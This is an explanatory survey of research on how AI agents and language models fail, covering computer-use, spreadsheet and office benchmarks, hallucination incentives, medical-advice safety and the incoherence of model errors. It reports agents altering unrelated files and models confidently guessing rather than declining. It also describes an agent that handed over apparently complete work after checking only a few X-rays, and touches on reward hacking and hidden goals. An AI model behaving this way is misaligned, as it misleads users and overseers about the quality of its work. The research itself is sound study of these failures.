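Zhang and colleagues had people label 204 failed OSWorld runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5. The labellers traced each failure to the earliest step that introduced a new error. They attributed 110 failures (54%) to errors in reasoning and control, such as ignoring one of the user's constraints or losing track of progress. Another 36 (18%) came from misreading the screen, and 25 (12%) from acting on the wrong target or clicking incorrectly. Reasoning and control was the largest class for all three models. Two labellers agreed on the broad class in about 95% of runs before discussing them, which is unusually high. However, they seem to have been checking diagnoses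 that a model had proposed, which may have made their answers more alike.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Of the 122 genuine failures, 35% were planning errors and 14% were execution and grounding errors. Another 39% were failures to check results, and in most of these the agent kept repeating an action that did nothing. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen still showed "No Results".

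It is debatable whether that agent misread the screen or reasoned badly about it. *OSReward* (2026) counts repetitive loops as reasoning errors but missed error pop-ups as perception errors. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, only 7% of genuine failures were grounding errors. Adding every case of fruitless repetition would raise the share of failures that might come from misreading the screen to 37%. Planning probably causes more failures than perception in these models, but the proportions depend heavily on how the labeller separates the two.

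More recent evidence also suggests that agents still have trouble perceiving the screen. *EgoUseBench* (2026) covers 604 failed runs by four models. In its ordinary computer-use setting, 90% of failures came from not matching the user's description to the right item on a website. Matching takes understanding as well as perception, so 90% is an upper limit on the share of these failures caused by perception errors. The models differed more when the request depended on changing first-person images. Kimi and Qwen3.5-27B still failed mainly at matching, while Terra and DeepSeek failed mainly at following what the user wanted, for example by pursuing an item after the request had changed.

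### From stalls to wrong values

Spreadsheet tasks allow a cleaner comparison of weak and strong models. In *SheetMind*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one agent system on 221 such tasks, using three different OpenAI models. The agent issues typed commands such as "sort" or "create chart", so it cannot misread a screenshot or miss a button. A program then compares the finished workbook with a reference copy.

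As the models improved, the share of failures in which the agent never finished the task fell from 59% to 42% to 30%, while the share with wrong values rose from 24% to 28% to 34%. The researchers give the counts behind these shares only for GPT-5-mini. The other counts in the table are calculated from the pass rates and could be off by one.

| Outcome | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
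| Correct | 93 | 129 | 135 |
| Never finished | 76 | 39 | 26 |
| Wrong values | 31 | 26 | 29 |
| Other faults, such as a wrong chart | 21 | 27 | 31 |
| All failures | 128 | 92 | 86 |

Wrong values affected about one task in eight with every model, and their share of failures rose only because stalls fell by two thirds. The other faults increased from 21 to 31, and all failures other than stalls rose from 52 to 60. On 221 tasks, that increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a fall.

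GPT-5 solved only six more tasks than GPT-5-mini, which could also be chance, so the useful comparison is between GPT-3.5 and the two newer models. All three failed the same 81 tasks, which make up nearly all of GPT-5's failures. These tasks may just be hard, but some may have faulty checks. Dong and colleagues found that 15% of the failure verdicts they audited were wrong, sometimes because the agent had solved the task in a way the checker did not recognise and sometimes because the task was impossible. If the spreadsheet test has similar flaws, some of its "wrong values" will persist however good the models become.

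*WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,600 everyday office tasks in seven languages. An agent might have to update a spreadsheet and email someone about it, in a workspace full of similar-looking files. It gets at most 30 steps. The researchers also checked whether the agent had changed any unrelated files. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Malformed commands per task | Tasks that hit the step limit | Tasks with an unrelated file changed | Tasks not completed correctly |
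| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 10% | 18% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 0.6 | 17% | 19% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17% | 26% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6 | 34% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 52% | 50% | 75% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 5.1 | 58% | 50% | 79% |

These figures are rates, so they show which errors become less frequent. From the weakest model to the strongest, malformed commands fall about thirteenfold, runs that hit the step limit about sixfold, damage to unrelated files only about threefold, and failed tasks by half. The stronger models fail most often by producing wrong output, while the smallest most often run out of steps.

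Damage to other files is easy to overlook. Gemini 3.1 Pro altered an unrelated file in about one in six of the tasks it completed correctly, and the smallest models did so in about half of theirs.

### Skipped steps and wrong approaches

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. Another model compared each agent's tool calls with a reference sequence. The paper reports that stronger models fail mostly by leaving out a required call, such as checking the calendar for conflicts before adding a meeting. This error made up 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures. Weaker models more often choose the wrong tool or keep repeating the same call, and these two errors made up over half of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures.

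Strong and weak models do not divide cleanly by type of failure. GPT-OSS-120B is among the lowest scorers, but 55% of its failures are omissions, a share typical of strong models. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest score but a smaller share of omissions (46% to 48%).

Rates are more informative than shares here too. Multiplying the shares by how often each model got its tool calls wrong, on one of the three software frameworks tested, gives 8 to 14 omissions per 100 scenarios, with no clear relation to the overall score. Wrong or repeated calls number 7 or 8 per 100 for the three best models and 9 to 14 for the other three. With only six models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that capability reduces wrong or repeated calls more reliably than it reduces omissions.

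Agents' Last Exam is a much harder test. Sun and colleagues built it with more than 250 professionals from their own past projects, in fields such as engineering, finance and video production. The best set-up in their main results, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, fully passed 24% of the public tasks and none in the hardest tier. They then classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code:

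| Source of failure | Share | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approach | 47% | Wrong strategy (30%), stopping early or leaving out part of the work (17%) |
| Understanding | 31% | Missing specialist knowledge (25%), invented facts or data (6%) |
| Execution | 22% | Wrong output format (10%), bugs (8%), trouble with graphical software (4%) |

The study's figures point more towards judgement as the main bottleneck, although the researchers conclude that it is domain knowledge. Missing specialist knowledge accounts for a quarter of the failures, and the labelling instructions reserved "wrong strategy" for errors that ignorance did not explain. Models did all the labelling, so even the broad proportions are uncertain. The breakdown covers only one model, so it cannot show a trend.

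About a third of the public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool, but agents often wrote scripts instead of opening it. This gave them fewer chances to misread the screen, which partly explains why the figure for graphical software is only 4%. The figure may therefore overstate how well agents read screens.

### Why the wrong answers remain

This is partly because early errors hide later ones. An agent that gets stuck on the third step never reaches the calculation on the ninth, so nobody finds out that it would have got the calculation wrong.

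In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) improved the agents' tools without changing the models, and some errors disappeared while others appeared. On 30 tasks with medical records, GPT-4.1 had failed ten times because it did not find all the information it needed. The new tools eliminated that error, but four runs then failed because the longer records used up the agent's budget of turns or text. In a set of shopping tasks, the agent failed to follow the customer's instructions three times with the new tools, which it had not done before.

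Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They restarted each run just before the original mistake and gave the agent a human expert's diagnosis of it. The agent corrected the mistake in 75 runs, but then made another serious one in 46 of those.

Feedback probably also affects which errors decline first. A malformed command produces an error message, and a program can detect a loop by checking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen. Developers can therefore penalise both in training without anyone reading the runs. A wrong average in a cell produces no error message, and only someone who already has the right answer can mark it wrong. In WorldBench, malformed commands decline first and wrong output last, as one would expect if feedback drove the improvement.

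The models in *Aegis* also made mistakes in sums and comparisons that they were capable of getting right. When the researchers repeated a failed calculation with only the relevant numbers, the model did it correctly every time. The researchers blame the instructions and earlier results that build up over a long task. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle long tasks better, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82 on scenarios in *Guardian Agent Bench* that needed one round of tool calls and 51 on those that needed seven.

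### What the person checking has to do

A stall is annoying, but the user can see that the work is unfinished and do it some other way. A wrong total in a finished workbook is harder to notice because the workbook looks just like a correct one.

Suppose a spreadsheet user notices every stall but only half of the other failures, roughly Panko's estimate for faulty formulas. The user would miss 26 bad workbooks out of 221 with GPT-3.5 and 30 with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 fails a third less often. GPT-5 is still much more useful, since it gets 42 more tasks right.

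Checking an agent's work can also amount to redoing it. In one task from Agents' Last Exam, the agent has to choose the better of two doctors' markings of a possible area of collapsed lung on each of nine chest X-rays. In a run that Sun and colleagues describe, the agent delivered all three required files with every case filled in, but it had looked closely at only a few of the images and decided the rest from coordinates and rules of thumb. It scored 0.33 out of 1. A supervisor would have had to open the X-rays to find the problem, because the files looked complete.

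An agent's design can make its errors easier to see. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini with an optional reflection agent, which checks each step, and an optional manager, which splits the instruction into smaller tasks.

| Set-up with GPT-5-mini | Correct | Visibly failed | Wrong but apparently complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No helpers | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| Reflection agent only | 60% | 5% | 35% |
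| Manager only | 57% | 19% | 25% |
| Both | 58% | 18% | 24% |

The reflection agent alone is the most accurate, but using it with the manager is probably better for a user who cannot check every workbook. The pair is about one point less accurate, a difference well within chance, and makes a third fewer hidden errors. The manager reduces hidden errors mostly by turning them into visible failures, and seldom by correcting them.

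Software can also check each action before the agent takes it. Naik and colleagues had a second model inspect every proposed tool call for missing steps, bad inputs and irrelevant calls. For Claude Opus 4.5, this fixed 30 of 151 failed scenarios and caused failures in only 2 of the 429 that had succeeded. Accuracy improved, but four fifths of the original failures remained.

### Training and size

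Model size, usually counted in parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), is a poor predictor of failures across developers. In WorldBench, Qwen-3-32B completed 48% of tasks without touching unrelated files, twice as many as Llama 3.3 70B and almost as many as GPT-5.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) compares DeepSeek V3 with V3.1, which has the same architecture and size but had much more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. On a benchmark of tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases, V3 scored 59.4% and V3.1 scored 92.2%, a 33-point gap that size cannot explain. IBM's Granite 4 Small, with about a twentieth of V3's parameters, scored 58.5%. Other differences between the two DeepSeek releases may have contributed to the gap, and Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, the company behind the benchmark.

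Roig also read 900 runs by three of the models, and the errors often look like bad habits. Granite had a tool for running Python code, but when asked for the average age of the customers in a file, it read the file and estimated the answer instead of calculating it. It failed all 30 times. In a database task, it guessed the names of tables instead of looking them up, and succeeded in 13 of 30 runs. With one sentence instructing it to look at the database's structure first, it succeeded in all 30. The model could already do the task, but a count of errors by model size would have made its failures look like a limit of small models.

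Capability and errors are still linked despite these results. V3.1 completes far more of the tasks, so it is the more capable model. Larger models also did better than smaller ones in the same family. In WorldBench, Qwen-3-32B did about four times as well as Qwen-3-4B, and Llama 3.3 70B did about twice as well as Llama 3.1 8B.

But training may also affect which errors a model makes, apart from how many. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.2 Pro fail in nearly identical ways, although GPT-5.2 Pro scores several points higher. Omissions make up 55% to 57% of each model's failures, and repeated calls make up about 21% to 22%. Similar training explains this resemblance more naturally than similar skill does, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

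## Factual questions and medical advice: missing knowledge and admitting it

Short factual questions isolate knowledge better than office tasks, which also test reading, planning and typing commands. In a typical test, a model has no search engine and must either answer from memory or reply "I don't know".

A model asked a factual question may not know the answer, and it may also fail to admit that. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model lacked the fact, which is a knowledge error, and it also gave a date instead of admitting that it did not know. Researchers call this kind of plausible falsehood a hallucination.

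Answering when it should decline is a different kind of error from lacking the knowledge. If the model overestimates what it knows, it makes a judgement error. If it is unsure and answers confidently anyway, the failure is closer to a goal error, because the user wanted the truth and not a convincing reply. It is rarely possible to tell which happened from the answer alone. Overestimation cannot explain every case, though, since Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

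### Knowing more and being wrong more often

Most factual tests report only how many answers were right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that also penalises wrong answers. It covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and the company behind it, Artificial Analysis, publishes three measures for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the percentage of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. The net score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

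In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in use since October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, which is the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it got 22 wrong. Gemini's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59 right and 5 wrong.

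| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 68 | about 59 |
| Wrong | about 22 | about 5 |
| Declined or partly answered | about 10 | about 37 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Claude answers more questions correctly than the other model, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers because it rarely declines to answer. It gives nine more right answers and about 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

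A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the list, 4%, but it is not among the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the statistics of a huge body of text. They compare writing true statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and false ones, and prove that, for a model fresh from pretraining,

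error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements that look plausible, and δ measures a kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the text it learned from. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in that text. There are 364 wrong dates for the one right date, so V/E is only 1/364. No method of sorting the right date from the wrong ones can beat chance, so the misclassification rate is about a half. δ is usually small after pretraining, so nearly every date the model produces will be false. A similar result covers facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays do, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

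Hallucination is still avoidable, because developers could teach a model to decline questions during post-training, the second stage of training, which turns a model that imitates text into a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer would therefore average 0.3 points by guessing and none by declining. Over 100 such questions, guessing would on average score 30 points and produce 70 false statements, while admitting it doesn't know would score zero.

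Suppose instead that each wrong answer costs k points. A guess made with confidence p is then worth p − (1 − p)k on average. The researchers propose that each test state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). With that penalty, a guess has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. At 30% confidence, the sums are:

| Stated threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess | Better choice |
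| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | Decline |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | Decline |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth can give some credit, but it may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. They doubt that adding a few special tests for hallucination will help much, because a model that learned to decline to answer would do well on those tests but lose points on the other benchmarks.

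The arithmetic is clearly right, but whether it explains how real models behave is less certain, because that depends on how hard developers train for these benchmarks. The paper supports the link with theory and its survey of benchmarks, not a training experiment. If the explanation is correct, models that know about the same amount should differ in how readily they guess, depending on how their developers trained them.

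### From Claude Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.1

Several releases of Claude in 2026 allow a rough test. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of wrong answers among six models on every factual benchmark in its system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic explains that the model achieved this mainly by declining to answer questions it was uncertain about.

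The successors to Opus 4.8 were more capable but guessed more. Some reports in June 2026 suggested that Claude Fable 5 hallucinated more than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 largely supports this. Both are configurations of one underlying model, with extra safeguards against misuse in Fable. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 four factual tests without web access, including AA-Omniscience. It gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8 on three of them, but its net score was well ahead on all four because it answered many more questions correctly.

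So the reports were right about the number of false statements, but whether Fable 5 was the less reliable model overall depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. At a threshold of 90%, where a wrong answer loses nine points, Opus 4.8 might score higher than Fable 5.

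Independent tests found a similar pattern. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first on AA-Omniscience with a net score of 40, seven points ahead of the previous leader, mainly because of its accuracy. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch, reports that the model ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. These results are for the public version of Fable 5, whose safeguards pass some questions to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis saw this in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, so the scores partly reflect Opus 4.8, though only slightly.

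Anthropic also tested the models on questions that contain falsehoods. In one test, it asked whether some invented thing existed, and then asked how people usually apply it, as if it were real. Opus 4.8 was the best at rejecting the premise both times, and Mythos 5 was second. In another test, the user proposed a wrong answer to a science or mathematics problem and sometimes pressed the model to accept it. Mythos 5 did better on this test than every Opus model in the comparison. Mythos 5, the more capable model, therefore did better than Opus 4.8 when it could work out the right answer itself, but not when it had to reject something invented.

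Opus 5, released later, shows the same tradeoff. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained seven points over Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Mythos 5.1 went further in the same direction. Anthropic found that it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

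Wrong answers fell with Opus 4.8 and then rose, so greater capability alone did not consistently reduce hallucination across these models. Anthropic says it trains Claude to decline when it is not confident, so it did not abandon that aim, but it does not explain the change. Training for other tasks may have rewarded giving an answer and outweighed the training to decline, as Kalai and colleagues would predict, but the published results cannot confirm this.

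### What doctors get wrong

A short factual question has one right answer, and the person asking can look elsewhere if the model declines to answer. Medical advice is harder to divide into known and unknown, because a doctor may know every relevant fact and still fail to put them together.

In 2005, Mark Graber and colleagues published an analysis of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, counting wrong, delayed and missed diagnoses as errors. They found the cases through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* describes how they reviewed the medical records and interviewed the doctors involved. They separated system failures, such as poor communication, from errors of thinking, which fell into three groups: faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis, in which the doctor processed or checked the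 information badly.

Errors of thinking contributed to about three quarters of the cases, according to *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, a later study that builds on the same categories. The most common was premature closure, a fault of synthesis in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering alternatives. Graber and colleagues found that inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

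Most of these were judgement errors, in the terms used for agents. That is roughly what one would expect of people with long training, who already know most of the facts they need. The pattern may not hold for beginners, and the cases were not a random sample. Reviewers who know the right diagnosis may also find it easy to say that the doctor stopped thinking too soon. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model which passes medical exams will give safe advice.

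### What language models leave out of medical advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured the safety of models' medical advice. They selected 100 cases in ten specialties, such as cardiology and dermatology, from real messages in which family doctors at Stanford asked specialists about a patient, and altered the details to protect privacy. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. The researchers merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 possible actions.

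Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action for its case from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scored 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one that scored 3 or less is an error of commission. The two ends of the scale mark severe potential harm, and the researchers counted harm as severe only if all three physicians agreed. Another language model compares each piece of advice with the ratings. In the current version, it agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another.

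That version, from mid-2026, covers 20 general models and four specialised clinical tools. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained at least one error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice.

The large share of omissions partly reflects the rating sheets. In the study's first round, omissions made up 77% of the models' severe errors, but also 64% of those made by a program that picked actions at random, because the cases contained more ways to do serious harm by leaving something out than by acting. Omission was therefore a weakness of the models, but a smaller one than its share of errors suggests.

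One error of commission involved a woman with advanced skin cancer who had a severe reaction five days after a dose of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the reaction severe and advised warning her that a second could be worse, but still recommended the next infusion, given more slowly and with protective drugs. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it, citing guidance to stop the drug after a reaction of that grade. Gemini may not have learned this guidance, which would be a knowledge error, or it may have learned it but given too much weight to the patient's wishes, which would be a judgement error.

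Omissions are even harder to classify. A model may leave out a test because it lacks the relevant medical knowledge, gives the test low priority, or interprets the question more narrowly than the doctor meant. Wu and colleagues note that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which models and family doctors alike may not treat as part of the answer. Their automatic grader also tends to mark an action as missing if the model only implied it.

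Missing knowledge seems to have been only part of the problem. General models gave better advice when the researchers' prompt asked for complete recommendations. That prompt could not add medical knowledge, so the models must have known some of what they left out. The specialised tools did not need the prompt, probably because their makers had already written similar instructions into them.

Doctors who used a model had a related problem. In a randomised trial, 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each, some with the help of GPT-5.4. Access to the model improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. If they had added all its recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than either the doctors or the model did separately.

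### Restraint and benchmark scores

Saying less when unsure is a remedy for hallucination on factual questions, but it can be dangerous in medicine. The first round of NOHARM measured restraint, or how well a model avoided actions that the experts considered of doubtful value. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest restraint of the single models. It also had the lowest score for completeness, recommending all the important actions in only 28% of cases, compared with 67% for the best system. Across the models and combinations of models tested, safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint.

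General benchmark scores predicted safety only moderately. Across the 31 models in the first round, safety had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 0.64 with LMArena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Each accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in safety. Scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, did not significantly predict safety, and no benchmark predicted completeness. Nor did a model's size, age or whether it was a reasoning model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two did not differ significantly on severe errors.

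These comparisons probably understate the effect of capability, because all the models came out within about a year and correlations shrink when the range of ability is narrow. The change between the two rounds also suggests progress. The best system risked severe harm in about 9% of cases in the first round and 2.9% in the second. Recommending nothing risked severe harm in about 29% of cases in the first round and 37% in the second, which suggests that the second round's scoring was stricter. More capable general models may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers changed their prompts and grading between rounds, and several specialised tools did better than general models in the second.

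Omissions also made up a smaller share of severe errors in better systems. In the first round, the top models outperformed the others largely because they recommended more of the tests that the patients needed. Omissions in medical advice therefore seem to decrease with capability, whereas the skipped steps in Naik and colleagues' office tasks had no clear relation to overall score.

### What capability fixes

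More capable models know more facts. Among models whose size is public, Artificial Analysis finds a strong relationship between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Greater capability also removes some false answers that have little to do with missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and reliably counted one D.

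Rare facts will remain a problem for a model working from memory, because it has few or no examples to learn from. Search can supply many of these facts without a larger model. But search sometimes fails, and a model that has learned to guess may then do so.

A model's willingness to decline to answer depends much more on its developer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its benchmark, Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models led because of their accuracy. A year later, Claude had the highest accuracy and two Gemini models had the lowest hallucination rates. Models from all these companies had become more capable, so capability cannot explain the reversal. Capability may help a model recognise what it does not know. But research that Kalai and colleagues cite shows that models' internal activity already contains signals of whether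 an answer is likely to be right, so many models could probably decline more often than they do.

The number of wrong answers equals the number of questions the model does not get right multiplied by its hallucination rate. Suppose a new model answers 70 questions in 100 correctly where the old one answered 40. If both have a hallucination rate of 50%, wrong answers fall from 30 to 15. But if the old model's rate was only 25%, it also gave 15 wrong answers, so the number does not fall. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the hallucination rate rose from 36% to 50%. To give no more wrong answers than Opus 4.8, Opus 5 would have had to reduce the number of questions it did not get right by more than a quarter.

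## Repeated runs and requests for help: random errors and self-knowledge

A language model does not always respond to the same input in the same way. When an office agent sorts thousands of invoices, the user cannot tell from the error rate alone whether it fails on the same invoices every time or on different ones. If the same invoices fail each time, the user can learn which ones to check, but otherwise the user has to check them all or run the agent several times and compare the results.

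### Two agents with the same error rate

Suppose two agents each sort the same ten invoices into four accounts many times. The steady agent always gets the same seven right and puts each of the other three into the same wrong account every time. The erratic agent puts any given invoice into the right account in 70% of runs and into each of the three wrong accounts in 10%. Both agents misfile an average of 30% of invoices.

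Statisticians divide such errors into two parts. Bias is how far the agent's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define the incoherence of a model's errors as the share that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / total error, where total error = bias² + variance

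To compute it, we write the right answer as (1, 0, 0, 0), with a 1 for the right account and a 0 for each of the others. A wrong answer such as (0, 1, 0, 0) differs from it in two places, so the squared distance is 2. The steady agent has an error of 2 on each of its three bad invoices, and all of it is bias. The erratic agent's average answer to any invoice is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which gives a bias² of 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. Its average error is 30% of 2, or 0.6, so the remaining 0.48 is variance.

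| Total over ten invoices | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias² | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Variance | 0 | 4.8 |
| Total error | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

This calculation uses the Brier score, one of three versions in the paper. The main results use a different measure of the distance between probabilities, but the patterns are similar.

Taking the most common answer from many runs would correct nearly all of the erratic agent's errors but none of the steady agent's. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Repeated runs are less useful for agents that act in the world, because an agent can't send a payment ten times and keep only the most common result.

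Bias can come from several of the four kinds of error. The steady agent may have learned a false rule about travel costs, which is a knowledge error, or it may be hiding costs in an account that nobody audits, which is a goal error. Variance more typically comes from execution slips and close judgements.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues asked whether very capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no consistent goal. In summer 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its goals. They generally collected at least 30 responses to each question.

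The researchers sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them or, for software tasks, by how many actions the models took. Incoherence rose with length in every setting. Because harder questions usually take longer, the researchers also compared longer and shorter responses to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer responses were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

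However, raising the models' reasoning budget, the setting that controls how long they reason, improved accuracy, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Length of reasoning is an unreliable measure of capability because a larger budget can make a model better, while an unusually long response within the same budget may just mean that the task is hard for the model.

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones, and their errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved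 surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so a greater share of the remaining error was random.

Like any error share, incoherence can rise while random errors become rarer, as it does when a new model cuts bias faster than variance.

### Objections to the measure

Critics objected that incoherence, defined this way, has little to do with whether a model has coherent aims. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would hardly ever fail, yet it would count as almost entirely incoherent. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. Randomness can also be part of a good strategy for a single aim, as in poker, where a player has to bluff unpredictably. The critics concluded that the experiments provided very little evidence about whether a superintelligent system would pursue goals of its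 own.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the original blog post was sloppy in places. The team revised it to make clear that the measure covers only the make-up of errors, not how often a model fails. But he defended the main argument. He argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. If a model's errors were nearly all variance, any wrong goals it pursued should differ between copies and from moment to moment, which he thought much safer. He made an exception for models that developers had directly trained towards a wrong goal.

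The reply is convincing about what bias means, but less so about what the tests could detect. Most of the tests had a known right answer, and a model with hidden aims might have no reason to get a chemistry question wrong. The exception is also large, because it includes reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as other errors disappear. Their results are therefore better evidence about honest mistakes than about goal errors.

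Another criticism is that longer responses may disagree more often because of the questions, whatever model produced them. Comparing long and short responses to the same question holds its overall difficulty constant, but a short argument can make one answer plausible where a long argument can make several plausible. The reasoning-budget experiment gives this criticism some support, since incoherence did not rise when the researchers made the models reason for longer. The link between task length and incoherence could have this cause even if it is "extremely robust", as Sohl-Dickstein described it. Either way, the link is useful as a warning sign, because a response that took unusually long is less likely to be repeatable.

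### Solving a task once and solving it every time

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability in agents directly. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the others.

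Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness setting at zero where the developer allowed it. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with 20% probability. They combined the results into twelve metrics covering four broad areas, which they borrowed from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Area | Metric | What it measures |
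| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Order of actions | Whether they use them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether the runs take similar time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much survives when data formats or field names change |
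| | Wording | How much survives when the instructions are rephrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination combined |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How serious the breaches are |

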